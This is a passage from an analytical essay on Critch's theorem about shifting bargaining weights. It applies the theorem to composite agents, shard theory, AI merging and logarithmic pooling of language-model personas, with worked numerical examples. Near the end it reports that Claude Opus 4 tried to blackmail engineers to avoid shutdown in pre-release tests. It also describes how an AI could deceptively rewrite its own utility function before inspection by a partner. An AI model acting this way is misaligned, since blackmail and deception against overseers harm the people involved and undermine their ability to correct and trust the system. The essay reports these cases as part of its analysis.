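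The neighbour's gifts also raise a problem for both tests. Each choice passes the no-betting test by itself, because it affects only one person, whose own belief supports it. But the two choices fail when taken together, since no shared probability of red is both above 70% and below 30%. If the gifts are equally valuable, the belief-neutral criterion also rejects the choices, because Alice and Bob will get exactly one gift between them, whereas the two lotteries would give them 1.4 on average. A planner who followed this criterion would overrule them both, although neither one's choice makes the other worse off.

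Brunnermeier and colleagues accept this kind of conclusion for seat belts. Each driver may know the average accident rate but believe that accidents happen to other people, and the criterion can then support a law requiring everyone to wear a seat belt. Most people would probably accept that law, but it is less clear that they would want a planner to choose Alice's lottery for her.

Recent work tries to solve this problem by letting people be unsure of their own probabilities. Suppose Alice finds any chance of red from 40% to 90% plausible, Bob finds any chance from 10% to 60% plausible, and each prefers an option only if it is better under every probability they find plausible. As Nakamura reports, Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon showed in 2016 that a group of such people can respect everyone's tastes as long as at least one probability is plausible to all of them. Here the group could use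 the shared range, 40% to 60%. In this example, Alice and Bob no longer both prefer the bet, because it would be worth only 12 to Alice at a 40% chance of red and only 12 to Bob at a 60% chance.

Nakamura's own theorem shows that this solution is fragile. He lets people find some probabilities more plausible than others, and proves that the group can give everyone weight only if some probability is most plausible to all of them. If Alice's most plausible chance of red is 51% and Bob's is 50%, the group again can't give both of them weight, however similar their views are otherwise.

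Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, find that unanimity can be spurious even among people whose ranges of probabilities are identical. They consider the principle that if people may withhold judgement and nobody judges X to be at least as good as Y, the group shouldn't either. Suppose that under a reform one politician would gain 30 and the other would lose 70, and world events will decide which of them gains. Both think that each one's chance of gaining could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 80%. At an 80% chance, a politician expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, so neither can judge the status quo to be at least as good. The principle then forbids the group to judge it so, although the two would lose 40 in total whatever happens. They agree only because each relies on a different part of the same range.

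Their solution is to apply the principle only where tastes agree. The group's set of probabilities must then include at least one weighted average of each combination of its members' plausible probabilities. This prevents the group from dropping an inconvenient opinion. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies a related problem for choices with known odds. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) starts instead from the belief-neutral approach and examines which belief a planner should choose if she fears that everyone's beliefs are distorted.

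### Cooperation and fairness

Critch agrees with much of the objection and doesn't recommend his own rule. He told Filan that the rule reveals a conflict between cooperation and fairness. The agreement that looks best to everyone beforehand rewards whoever has the more accurate beliefs, which he considers unfair to the people who were misinformed. They would lose only once in a single deal, but could keep losing influence for as long as an AI system ran.

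He didn't conclude that weights should stay fixed, because fixed weights miss opportunities for cooperation and, he thought, would also need a fairness constraint. He said he didn't know the right balance. He thought the most likely way his work could do harm, though still an improbable one, was that someone would simply run the formula.

One reply to the fairness objection is that the principals consented. Under Critch's assumptions, Alice knows what Bob believes and has taken it into account, and nobody has deceived her. The pear tree example shows what we lose if we ignore such consent. But in real negotiations, one side often knows why the other is wrong. Filan pointed out that making every trade fully informed would take a lot of communication, and that some knowledge, such as how someone will come across on a podcast, is hard to put into words. Critch accepted that people are sometimes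 comfortable with unequal information. He could also imagine a future where informed trade is a right, as education is now.

Another reply is that such bets can make cooperation more likely. Suppose the two gentlemen could shoot at a target instead of dueling, with the winner gaining 1 and the loser losing 1. The better shot would win either contest, and each man is 90% sure that he is the better shot. Each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from the duel, so neither would accept a peaceful settlement worth 0. But each expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from the target contest, so both would agree to it. The contest also passes the no-betting test when compared with the duel, because the winner does equally well and the loser loses 1 instead of 5. Whether a bet is objectionable therefore depends on what would happen without it.

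Two nations that each expect to win a race to build powerful AI may be in a similar position. Each might reject a joint system with fixed, equal weights but accept one in which it expects its influence to grow. This works only if the two nations also make different predictions about what the joint system will observe. Critch worries that without an agreement, countries could fight over AI as they have fought over oil, or companies could waste effort fighting over technical standards.

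The same reasoning can also lead people into a bad deal. Suppose Alice and Bob could each get 25 for certain elsewhere. They would turn down the split, which is worth 20 to each, but accept the bet, and end up with 30 between them instead of 50. Making agreement more likely is valuable when the alternative is a duel, but not when it is a good offer from someone else.

The last reply is that shifting weights reward accuracy. Filan compared the agreement to the stock market, where people with different beliefs trade and the better-informed ones gain. He argued that such institutions are stable and leave most people better off than the alternatives. Critch, who once worked as a trader, agreed that the market encourages better prediction and said he wouldn't abolish it. But he objected that it gives more resources to those who can already afford to predict well, and cited the Occupy Wall Street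 protests as evidence that many people don't accept the result.

In Critch's theorem, the incentive to predict well is also limited. The priors are fixed when the principals choose the policy, so the rule rewards research they do before then but not afterwards. Alice's garden also doesn't matter more than Bob's roof just because she is better at forecasting the weather.

Filan noted that people who know little about individual companies can protect themselves by buying an index fund, which holds a share of the whole market. With three or more principals, Critch's rule allows something similar. Suppose Carol joins Alice and Bob, each with a weight of one third, and adopts the average of their two priors as her own. She then gives red a probability of 50%, the same as the weighted average of all three. If the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 0.6 and Bob's falls to 0.07, but Carol's stays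 at one third. As long as she keeps updating that prior, her weight will never change, whatever the robot observes. However, the robot will judge what is good for her using Alice's and Bob's beliefs.

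## When an agent's own values carry separate world models

In Critch's proof, a principal is only a utility function paired with a prior, so the principals don't have to be different people. One agent might contain several such pairs. *A fungibility theorem* had already applied the convexity argument to several values held by one person.

Abram Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, shows why the mathematics carries over. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. Action A is worth 2 in both worlds, action B is worth 1 in the first and 10 in the second, and action C is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Tossing a coin between B and C is worth 5.5 on average in either world, so the agent has no reason to choose A. If no other option or mixture of options is better in both worlds, then an option maximizes expected value for some probabilities over the worlds. The proof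 doesn't depend on their being worlds, so we can treat them as two people instead, and the probabilities become Harsanyi's weights. If each person also has a prior over observations, we get Critch's theorem. We can also treat them as two values inside one person.

A *composite agent* is an agent whose behaviour results from several internal values that conflict and combine. These values take the place of the principals, and each value's world model supplies the probabilities for scoring a policy. By the theorem, if the values have separate priors over what the agent will observe, and the agent follows a policy that is Pareto optimal by those priors, then control shifts towards the values whose models best predict those observations. These conditions may not hold for a person with several values, who might use one world model for all of them or always act on the strongest impulse of the moment.

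### Do shards share a world model?

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory*, an account of internal values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes a *shard* as an influence on decisions, created by past rewards and activated by particular situations. When someone sees a friend smile, for example, the brain's reward centre responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. The resulting shard favours similar choices in similar situations.

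In the usual version of shard theory, shards share one world model. According to *Broad picture of human values*, a forum post on its writer's own understanding of the theory, a developing brain learns a world model together with heuristics attached to it, and these heuristics are the shards. Pope and Turner write in their original post that shards "are not full subagents", and they compare most of them to a bacterium or a thermostat. On this view, even an advanced shard has no world model of its own. This is a guess about how brains and trained AI systems work, and there is little evidence about advanced shards.

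If the guess is right, the shards have the same priors and Critch and Russell's corollary applies. A Pareto-optimal policy then keeps each shard's weight fixed, even as new evidence changes what the agent expects.

A shard's influence also changes with the situation. For example, an urge to be sociable is stronger when a friend is nearby. Unlike the shift in Critch's theorem, this change doesn't depend on what each shard predicted, and it can make the agent's policy worse for every shard. Someone who sets money aside every morning and pays a fee to withdraw it every evening could save more and spend more by choosing a fixed amount for each.

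There are also reasons to think values might have separate models. *ricraz's shortform* objects to treating shards as mere heuristics, and argues that they lie on a spectrum from heuristic to agent. Ordinary moral shards, such as concern for other people's welfare, could combine into a subagent that plans for the best consequences. It would have to predict those consequences, and might develop its own model to do so, although it could also use the shared one.

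Memory is another possible source of separate world models. People remember bad events more easily when they are upset, so a value that is mostly active in bad moods may rely on a different sample of the past. The memory of a meal that made someone ill is both a reason to be careful and a forecast about similar meals. If the brain stores motives and forecasts together in this way, two values in the same person could come with different predictions.

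### Fifty harmless meals

Suppose Dana works abroad for 51 days in a place where the canteen serves an unfamiliar dish every day. She has two values. Her caution assigns −10 to an illness and 0 to anything else. Her love of novelty assigns 1 to each unfamiliar dish she eats, whether or not it makes her ill, and 0 to a familiar one. In the model paired with her caution, the chance of illness is 20% per unfamiliar dish. In the model paired with her love of novelty, it is 2%. Neither model learns from experience, and the two values start with equal weights.

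For the first fifty days, Dana has to eat what the canteen serves. On the last day she can choose a familiar dish instead, which scores 0 for both values. If caution's current weight is c, the unfamiliar dish scores

c × (−10 × 0.2) + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − 3c

She therefore eats it only if c is below 1/3. With her initial weights, she would refuse.

None of the first fifty dishes makes Dana ill. The novelty model gave each harmless meal a probability of 98% and the caution model gave it 80%, so each meal multiplies the odds in favor of the novelty model by 0.98/0.8, or 1.225. After fifty meals the odds are 1.225⁵⁰, about 25,500 to 1, and she eats the unfamiliar dish.

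An illness would reduce the odds by a factor of only 0.2/0.02, or 10, to about 2,550 to 1, canceling the effect of roughly eleven harmless meals. After fifty harmless meals, Dana would need five illnesses in a row before refusing an unfamiliar dish.

This is reasonable as a judgement about the two forecasts. Fifty harmless meals in a row have a 36% chance if the illness rate is 2%, and about one chance in 70,000 if it is 20%. Over a long period, weight moves towards novelty if the true rate is anywhere below about 8%, and towards caution if it is above that. But Dana's aversion to illness has lost influence along with the bad forecast.

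### The same meals with one shared model

Now suppose both of Dana's values use the same model. It starts with equal probability on illness rates of 20% and 2%, so it gives the first dish an 11% chance of making her ill. After fifty harmless meals, it gives the next dish a 2% chance. The weights on her two values stay at one half each throughout.

The table compares this Dana with the one whose values have separate models. It adds two dishes she might be offered on the last day, for which every model gives the same chance of illness. Each number is a dish's score, and she eats the dish if its score is above zero.

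| Dish | One shared model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| unfamiliar dish, if she could choose on the first day | −0.05 (refuses) | −0.50 (refuses) |
| unfamiliar dish on the last day | 0.40 (eats) | 1.00 (eats) |
| shellfish with a 30% chance of illness | −1.00 (refuses) | 1.00 (eats) |
| dish that is certain to make her ill | −4.50 (refuses) | 1.00 (eats) |

Both versions of Dana would refuse ordinary dishes at first and eat them at the end, but they differ over the shellfish. With a shared model, Dana has learned that canteen food is safer than she thought, but she dislikes illness as much as before, so she refuses the shellfish. With separate models, caution has a weight of only about 1/25,500, so she eats it and would even eat something certain to make her ill.

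Neither of her values has changed, and an illness still scores −10 under caution. But evidence about how often canteen food causes illness has changed what she pursues, even though it has no bearing on how bad it is to be ill.

### Models that overlap

Values could share part of a world model. For example, their world models could give the same predictions about some subjects but not others. If the predictions tied to Dana's values match for traffic and prices but differ for food, only the outcomes of meals change the values' weights.

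This works only if the disagreement about food doesn't affect other predictions. Suppose the caution model predicts illness on the assumption that the kitchen is dirty. It will then also give a higher probability to a health inspector's visit, so a visit would change the weights too.

The values might instead share part of every forecast. Suppose each model's forecast blends a common estimate of 11% with the model's own original figure.

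| Share of the forecast that is common | Caution's forecast | Novelty's forecast | Odds against caution after 50 harmless meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 2% | 25,500 to 1 |
| half | 15.5% | 6.5% | 158 to 1 |
| 90% | 11.9% | 10.1% | 2.7 to 1 |
| all | 11% | 11% | 1 to 1 |

Sharing half of the forecast greatly reduces the shift. But even a small disagreement adds up over time. With 90% of the forecast shared, the odds would still reach about 25,000 to 1 after 500 harmless meals, and the weights stay fixed only if the whole forecast is shared.

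In a third case, both models include the same explanations and are updated on experience, but they start with different degrees of confidence. Suppose the caution model gives a 90% probability to the 20% illness rate and 10% to the 2% rate, while the novelty model does the reverse. After fifty harmless meals, both predict illness about 2% of the time. The odds against caution are then about 9 to 1, and further meals can't push them higher, so caution keeps a weight of about 0.1. Dana would still eat the shellfish, which scores 0.6, but she would refuse the dish that is certain to make her ill, which scores −0.1.

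The influence a value can lose therefore depends heavily on whether its model can learn. In this case, caution loses most of its influence if its forecast starts out poor but can improve, and nearly all of it if the poor forecast is fixed.

### One weight for every subject

In the theorem, each value has a single current weight, which applies to every decision the agent makes. A value whose model forecasts badly in one field therefore loses influence in every field.

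Suppose Dana also has to decide whether to go hiking in the mountains, where storms occur on 30% of days. Her caution model gives the correct figure, while her novelty model says 10%. Each day of mountain weather moves the log odds towards caution by

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.154

on average. After the fifty meals, caution would need about 66 days of this to get back to even odds. Until then, her love of novelty decides almost alone whether she hikes, and it does so using a forecast that understates the danger by two thirds. Her caution has the better model of storms, but its record with food has left it with almost no say.

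An obvious remedy is to give each value a separate weight for each subject. But this conflicts with Pareto optimality. Suppose caution counts nine times as much as novelty in decisions about hiking, and novelty counts nine times as much as caution in decisions about food. If the agent can adjust both kinds of decision by small amounts, it will push each one until the last unit gained for the favoured value costs the other value nine. It could then make two changes:

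- Eat slightly more cautiously, which costs novelty 1 unit and gains caution 9.
- Hike slightly more adventurously, which costs caution 1 unit and gains novelty 9.

Together, these changes produce a gain of 8 units on each value, calculated with that value's own model. The agent has to use a single weight if it is to leave no such gains unused.

Dana could avoid the problem by pooling her values' forecasts before adopting a policy, applying the novelty model to food and the caution model to storms for both values. The values would then have the same prior, and their weights would never change. This amounts to building the shared model that shard theory assumes from the start.

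### How an agent could lose a good value

Accurate forecasts don't make a value good. Suppose Dana values both helping her friends and looking after her own interests, and each value has its own model of how often friends repay loans. The model for helping friends predicts 95%, while the model for her own interests predicts 70%, which is correct. If the two values start with equal weight, self-interest typically outweighs helping her friends by 1000 to 1 after about 21 loans.

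The shift affects more than her lending. If a friend goes into hospital, Dana's wish to help now counts for almost nothing when she decides whether to visit. Her mistake about how often people repay loans doesn't show that she was wrong to care about her friends. Giving her wish to help a much higher initial weight would not protect it for long, because another 21 loans would typically cancel a thousandfold increase.

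*Complete Class* acknowledges that Critch's rule is similarly harsh when applied to groups. It compares the rule with *futarchy*, a system proposed by the economist Robin Hanson with the motto "vote on values, but bet beliefs". People who bet badly in a futarchy lose money, and with it some influence over how policy is carried out, but they keep an equal vote on what the policy should aim for. Under Critch's rule, members in effect bet their votes. Demski suggests this might be less harsh in practice, because members would not want to bet everything away, and the others would want to look after anyone who did.

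These protections are weaker inside one agent. The theorem fixes how far each observation moves the weights, so a value can't reduce how much weight it risks on its predictions. It can keep some influence only if its utility function makes the last small share of what it favours very valuable. Once a value has lost its influence, the agent will still pursue what that value favoured only if the remaining values also favour it. Dana might still visit her friend in the hospital because she enjoys the company, but if she doesn't enjoy it, she would have no other reason to go.

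### Facts that feel like moral answers

The hidden coin in the mixture problem is a device for the proof, but Critch also considers treating it as real. One hidden fact would then determine both how the world works and what the agent ought to pursue. In Dana's case, either illness is common and she ought to avoid it, or illness is rare and she ought to seek new experiences. Her observations would be evidence about both how common illness is and what she ought to pursue.

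Critch connects this to *moral realism*, the view that moral questions have objectively right answers. He admits the interpretation is somewhat unnatural, and that people often consider it a mistake to mix claims about what is with claims about what ought to be. But many people feel they can find moral answers by observing the world. Critch suggests that someone who roughly follows a Pareto-optimal policy for several outlooks might experience a shift of weight towards one of them as discovering a moral truth. This could happen even if each outlook revises only its beliefs and never its values.

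After her fifty meals, Dana might say that she used to be timid and has since learned what matters in life. We can test whether she has by exchanging the two models. Suppose her caution came with the 2% forecast and her love of novelty with the 20% one. An unfamiliar dish would then score 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.4 on the first day, so she would want to eat it. But each harmless meal would move weight towards caution. After eight meals, caution's weight would pass 5/6, and she would refuse the ninth dish if she could. She might then say that she used to be reckless and has learned to take care of herself.

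The same harmless meals would support opposite moral conclusions, depending only on which forecast happened to accompany which value. Her feeling of discovery is therefore poor evidence that she has found a moral truth. A moral realist could reply that the pairing isn't always an accident, because the experience that gives someone an accurate model may also give them better values. That might sometimes be true, but it needs a separate argument, which the theorem doesn't provide. Critch's suggestion explains how the feeling could arise whether or not moral truths exist.

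### Could an observer tell the difference?

Suppose another person, Erin, has no conflicting values but is unsure what is valuable. She thinks there is a 50% chance both that unfamiliar dishes cause illness 20% of the time and that avoiding illness is what matters. She gives the other 50% to the possibility that they cause illness 2% of the time and that new experiences are what matters. Could someone watching Dana and Erin tell them apart?

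If Dana and Erin both follow their best policies and break ties the same way, they will make identical choices, because Erin's problem is the mixture problem and Dana's Pareto-optimal policy is a solution to it. Desai and colleagues make the same point about their agent, whose belief about the coin is the same as its belief about which utility function is "correct". Offering Dana and Erin bets on the next meal wouldn't help tell them apart, since the bets would become part of the same problem.

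An observer could still recognize someone whose uncertainty about values has nothing to do with the facts. Suppose Frank is equally unsure whether avoiding illness or seeking new experiences matters, but would make the same forecasts about food in either case. He then learns nothing about what matters from fifty harmless meals, so he refuses the shellfish, as Dana does when her values share a model. Erin eats it, and so does Dana when her values have separate models.

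A third kind of person would also make the same choices. Grace is certain that the illness rate is 2% and knows exactly what she wants, but how much she minds illness depends on her experience. She values an illness at −100 on the first day, divides this figure by 1.225 after every harmless meal, and multiplies it by 10 after every illness. On the first day, she expects −100 × 0.02 = −2 from the risk of illness, the same as −10 × 0.2 under Dana's caution. From then on, her dislike of illness changes at the same rate as the odds between Dana's two values, so Grace eats an unfamiliar dish exactly when Dana does.

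Dana, Erin and Grace order the same lunch, but they differ internally. Dana has two values, Erin has one uncertain view about value, and Grace has one taste that changes with experience. Demski calls the link between beliefs and social weights "an amusing mathematical pun" and warns that a shared derivation doesn't make two things the same. That warning also applies to these three.

An observer would therefore need other evidence, and looking inside might not settle the matter, because Erin also has to keep track of both forecasts, each of which belongs to a possibility she takes seriously. The difference would be easier to see if Dana's values sometimes departed from their joint policy. Suppose a frightening story about food poisoning made Dana more cautious for a week, although both models had predicted its contents equally well. The same story would give Erin no reason to change her mind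 about what matters, so a lasting pattern of such episodes would suggest that Dana has separate values competing for control.

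## Would real composite agents follow this rule?

Alice and Bob can write their robot's instructions together in the spring, but the parts of a single agent don't meet to agree on a policy. Critch's theorem applies to such an agent only if some process, such as bargaining, evolution or training, eliminates every policy that all the parts would gain by changing.

### Why parts might make contracts

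John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, first argued that parts can stop short of this. *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that behaves like a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Nobody can exploit such an agent with a cycle of trades, but it may have no single utility function. Wentworth shows that such a committee can reproduce any preferences without cycles over finitely many options. That makes the committee a convenient description, but it doesn't show that an agent with such preferences has separate parts.

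He later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) describes two people, John and David, who share a pizza and must both agree to any swap. They value three of the toppings as follows.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni. No utility function fits the pair's choices either. If each refusal meant that the two toppings were equally good, all three would be equally good, which contradicts their shared preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

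They can do better by signing a contract in advance. Suppose half the time they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With both vetoes in place, David expects 2 and John expects 1.5. If each gives up his veto, David expects 2.5 and John expects 2.

If three quarters of the offers are for pepperoni, David concedes too often, and the same contract lowers his expectation from 2.5 to 2.25. The post's solution is to randomize, for example by having David's promise take effect with a probability of only 1/3. They then end up with anchovy as often as before, and with pepperoni in place of mushroom. David expects 2.75 and John expects 1.5, each 0.25 more than with the vetoes. Unless bargaining breaks down, a committee can keep gaining from such contracts until a utility function describes its choices.

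The argument is informal, and it assumes that John and David agree about which offers to expect. Suppose instead that David thinks 90% of offers will be for pepperoni, while John thinks only 50% will. Let p be the probability that John's promise takes effect and q the probability that David's does. David gains only if q is below 0.22p, and John gains only if q is above 0.5p, so no contract of this kind benefits both.

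By Critch's definition, though, refusing every swap is already Pareto optimal among these policies. Suppose the initial weights are 0.6 for David and 0.4 for John. When someone offers pepperoni, the rule multiplies David's weight by 0.9 and John's by 0.5, giving 0.54 and 0.20. John's gain of 2 then counts for 0.40 and David's loss of 1 for 0.54, so refusing scores higher. When someone offers anchovy, David's gain counts for 0.12 and John's loss for 0.20, so refusing scores higher again. An observer who saw only the refusals couldn't tell whether David and John had failed to make a contract or had made an ideal one while holding different beliefs.

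*Why Not Subagents?* suggests that bets or insurance might rescue the deal, and in this case they can. If both give up their vetoes and John gives David something they both value at 0.9 whenever someone offers pepperoni, David expects to gain 0.11 and John expects to gain 0.05.

### What full merging would cost

The parts of a composite agent may have good reason to refuse a contract that would, in theory, benefit them all. For example, a married couple may each handle some decisions without always being able to consult each other, so their choices will sometimes clash. Both could do better if one of them made every decision and gave proper weight to the other's interests. But most people would refuse this arrangement, because nothing would force the one in charge to keep giving that weight. They would rather each keep some power and accept the waste caused by clashing choices.

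Merging also requires honest reports of each side's utility function and prior, and a full policy has to cover every situation in advance, including ones nobody has thought of. It may be easier to agree on a procedure that needs less trust, such as letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. An agent with many parts could use several such procedures. Its parts could trade in a prediction market to settle what the agent believes. They could bid for control of an action and collect the reward it brings, which gives a part little reason to bid more than it expects to earn. They could vote to settle values, with the agent drawing one ballot at random.

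If the votes stay separate from the market winnings, as in futarchy, a part that forecasts badly keeps its influence over the agent's goals, so Critch's rule describes the agent poorly.

Such procedures give Alice and Bob less than they expect from betting. In the original cake example, cutting and choosing gives each of them half a cake, worth 20. A random ballot gives each an even chance of a whole cake, for an expected value of 15. Each expects 27 from the bet. As long as both can see this difference, they have a reason to look for a way to make the bet safely.

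Computer programs may be able to verify agreements in ways that people cannot. Two AI systems could build a successor together, each watching the other, and hand over their resources only after both had checked its program. This would work best if the program contained an explicit utility function. A trained neural network may not contain a utility function that its partner could read. A system could also exaggerate its preferences by rewriting its own utility function before the inspection, and its partner would then find the exaggerated preferences in its program.

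The comparison with a marriage is weaker for parts of one organism. They survive or die together, so evolution favours cooperation between them more strongly than between two separate people. Standard training likewise adjusts a neural network to improve the performance of the whole. Both processes can remove internal waste without any part's consent, but they favour whatever spreads genes or earns reward, which may not be Pareto optimal by the parts' own priors. They would also tend to favour one good world model over several poor ones, and if the parts share a model, Critch's weights never change.

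Distrust is therefore a serious objection to using Critch's rule to predict what separate AI systems will agree to. It is less clear that the parts of a single agent could cheat one another, but also less clear that anything protects their separate interests.

### Changing one's mind by thinking

According to the forum post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, AI systems will probably coordinate much more easily than people do, for example by merging into one agent with a combined utility function. The simplest combination is a fixed weighted average, λU₁ + (1 − λ)U₂, but there are at least three reasons to doubt that two systems would choose it.

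Under this rule, a merged agent may put no effort into a goal that is hard to achieve. Suppose it can make ten cakes an hour for one owner or one cake an hour for the other, and each owner's utility is the number of cakes they get. With equal weights, it will work only for the first. The owners might still accept this if they don't yet know which of them will be easier to serve. If the odds are even, each expects five cakes an hour, compared with 2.75 if the agent always divides its time equally.

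Different priors are another reason, and Critch's theorem answers it with shifting weights.

The theorem doesn't deal with the remaining one, *logical uncertainty*, or uncertainty about things that already follow from what one knows, such as whether a particular 300-digit number is prime. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would be certain of the answer from the start, but a real reasoner has to work it out. Critch told Filan that no physical agent is Bayesian in this sense, because that would take infinite computation. People and computers change their beliefs just by thinking, and he called the omission of this a "major shortcoming" of his framework. His first version of the paper left the problem to future work.

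We could try to repair the rule by treating the result of each calculation as an observation, but the final weights may then depend on the order of the calculations. Suppose an agent has two parts with equal weights and is about to examine a long number. The first part knows that a number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digit sum is, and gives each a 1/3 probability of being divisible by 3. The second part hasn't noticed this connection, and gives a probability of 1/3 for the number and 1/2 for the digit sum. It will notice the connection as soon as the agent has checked either one.

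Both turn out to be true. If the agent divides the number first, each part assigns the result a probability of 1/3 and is then certain of the digit sum, so the weights stay equal. If the agent adds up the digits first, the first part assigns the result 1/3 and the second assigns it 1/2, so the second ends up with 1.5 times the weight of the first, even though the agent has learned the same two facts. A true Bayesian's weights can't depend on the order this way, because the probabilities multiply to the same product in any order. Whoever decides what the agent thinks about first could therefore influence whose goals it serves.

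Learning a new concept causes a related difficulty. An agent that had only the concept "illness" may learn to tell food poisoning from an allergy. It then has to decide how likely and how bad each one is, so its beliefs and goals change together. Critch's setting, however, fixes each principal's list of possible states and the utility function over them at the start.

### Multiplying the parts together

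*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) uses a different rule to combine an agent's parts. Each part i is a probability distribution Pᵢ over a finite set of outcomes, which serves as both a forecast and a goal. The utility of an outcome o for that part is log Pᵢ(o), so a part that wants soup for lunch gives soup a high probability. The idea comes partly from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts what it wants and acts to make the prediction come true. It also matches language model training, which maximizes the log probability of the training text.

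The composite agent's distribution is the *logarithmic pool*

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

where the weights β are not negative and sum to one, and Z rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. A *linear pool* would instead take the weighted average β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o). Part i gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution.

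Suppose one part of an agent would choose soup 90% of the time, curry 8% and noodles 2%. A second part would choose soup 90% of the time, curry 2% and noodles 8%. If the two parts have equal weights, each part's expected utility is as follows.

| How the agent chooses | Soup | Curry | Noodles | Each part expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each part's own distribution | 90% | 8% or 2% | 2% or 8% | −0.375 |
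| logarithmic pool | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 |
| linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.417 |
| always soup | 100% | 0% | 0% | −0.105 |

Both parts gain from the logarithmic pool because it chooses their shared favourite more often than either would alone.

Lee and colleagues prove that this is possible only with three or more outcomes. With two outcomes, A and B, the pool's probability for A always lies between the two parts' probabilities. The part with the lower probability for A can gain from a rise only if that probability is at least 1/2, and the part with the higher one can gain from a fall only if that probability is at most 1/2. Both conditions can't hold if the two probabilities differ.

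They also prove that parts can never all gain from a linear pool. A short way to see this uses their formula for a part's gain:

gain of part i = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ Pᵢ)

Here H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. An average of distributions has at least as much entropy as its members have on average. The weighted average of the gains therefore can't be above zero, so if one part gains, another must lose.

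Other theorems limit how far the logarithmic pool can help.

- Some sets of parts are incompatible. Whatever positive weights they have, at least one of them loses.
- A part can gain from joining a pool while one of its own sub-parts loses.
- Splitting a part into near-copies of itself can't make all the copies better off.
- No part gains from pooling with a uniform distribution.

On the other hand, if a distribution can be split into parts that all gain, so can every distribution close enough to it.

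These results concern whether the parts gain compared with acting alone, which is a weaker condition than Pareto optimality. In the lunch example, both parts would do much better if the agent always chose soup. The logarithmic pool maximizes the weighted sum of the parts' utilities plus the pool's entropy, so it gives up some utility for variety. If the parts could make contracts as John and David do, they would have a reason to leave the pool.

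### How each rule responds to evidence

Lee and colleagues analyse a single moment of choice. The weather example lets us compare the two rules over time. Alice thinks a dry summer is 80% likely, and Bob thinks it is 30% likely. A forecaster then announces that the summer will be dry. Both think the forecaster had a 90% chance of announcing this if the summer will be dry and a 30% chance if it will be wet, so each multiplies their odds on a dry summer by 3.

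| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 80% | 92.3% |
| Bob | 30% | 56.3% |
| linear pool, equal weights, members updated first | 55% | 74.3% |
| linear pool, updated as one forecast | 55% | 78.6% |
| logarithmic pool, equal weights, either way | 56.7% | 79.7% |

The two linear results differ. To get 78.6% by mixing the members' updated beliefs, we have to change their weights. Alice gave the announcement a probability of 78% and Bob gave it 48%, so the weights become 0.62 and 0.38. This is the same shift as in Critch's rule, and any linear mixture needs it to stay consistent with Bayes' rule.

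The logarithmic pool needs no shift in influence. It raises each member's odds to the power of that member's weight, then multiplies the results. The announcement multiplies the pooled odds by 3^β₁ × 3^β₂, which is exactly 3 when the weights sum to one. If each weight were 1, the factor would be 9, and the pool would count the announcement twice.

Fixed weights are a drawback when the members don't learn. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool combines the fixed 20% and 2% forecasts of illness from the canteen example into a forecast of 6.7%, which is unchanged after fifty harmless meals. By then the linear mixture's forecast has fallen to almost exactly 2%. The logarithmic pool would preserve the influence of Dana's caution, but only by continuing to rely on its bad forecast.

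### Personas in language models

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to language models, which can write in the voice of many characters. Users have reported that after developers train a model to be helpful, it can become easier to draw out a hostile opposite. This is called the Waluigi effect, after the rival of the video-game character Luigi. In the theory, Luigi is a part with helpful goals, and Waluigi is a part whose log probabilities tend to be lower where Luigi's are higher.

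Suppose training raises Luigi's weight while the model's overall behaviour hardly changes. Lee and colleagues prove that if no part on Luigi's side loses weight, some opposed part must gain weight to cancel Luigi's extra influence. This result depends heavily on behaviour hardly changing, since training that changes it more can strengthen Luigi without strengthening an opponent. A further theorem shows that, for the same small change to the model, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more, to a first approximation, than only strengthening Luigi.

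These proofs are about a model of neural networks, and they don't show that a trained network contains such parts. Most language models add up scores for each possible next word and turn the totals into probabilities. Any way of splitting those scores into a sum gives a logarithmic pool, and there are infinitely many ways to split them. Lee and colleagues also mention Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4, in pre-release tests, tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. That is evidence of an unwanted tendency, but it doesn't show that the tendency came with its own predictions about the world. A single policy with one world model could produce the same behaviour.

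However, we have a reason to expect something like Critch's shift in a system that has learned to predict many writers. Suppose half of its training texts come from kind writers, who insult someone in 1% of their sentences, and half from hostile ones, who do so in 30%. After one insult, the best forecast of the next sentence puts a weight of 0.97 on the writer being hostile. If the system then writes that sentence itself, the hostile persona largely determines what it writes.

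The analogy to Critch's rule is imperfect in two ways. First, under his rule, no principal gains weight by predicting the agent's own actions, but a pure text predictor treats its own earlier sentences as further evidence about who is writing. An insult it produced by chance would therefore also raise the weight of the hostile persona. Second, a persona's stated beliefs may differ from those the network uses to make predictions. For example, a model can imitate someone who thinks the Earth is flat while correctly predicting what that person will write.

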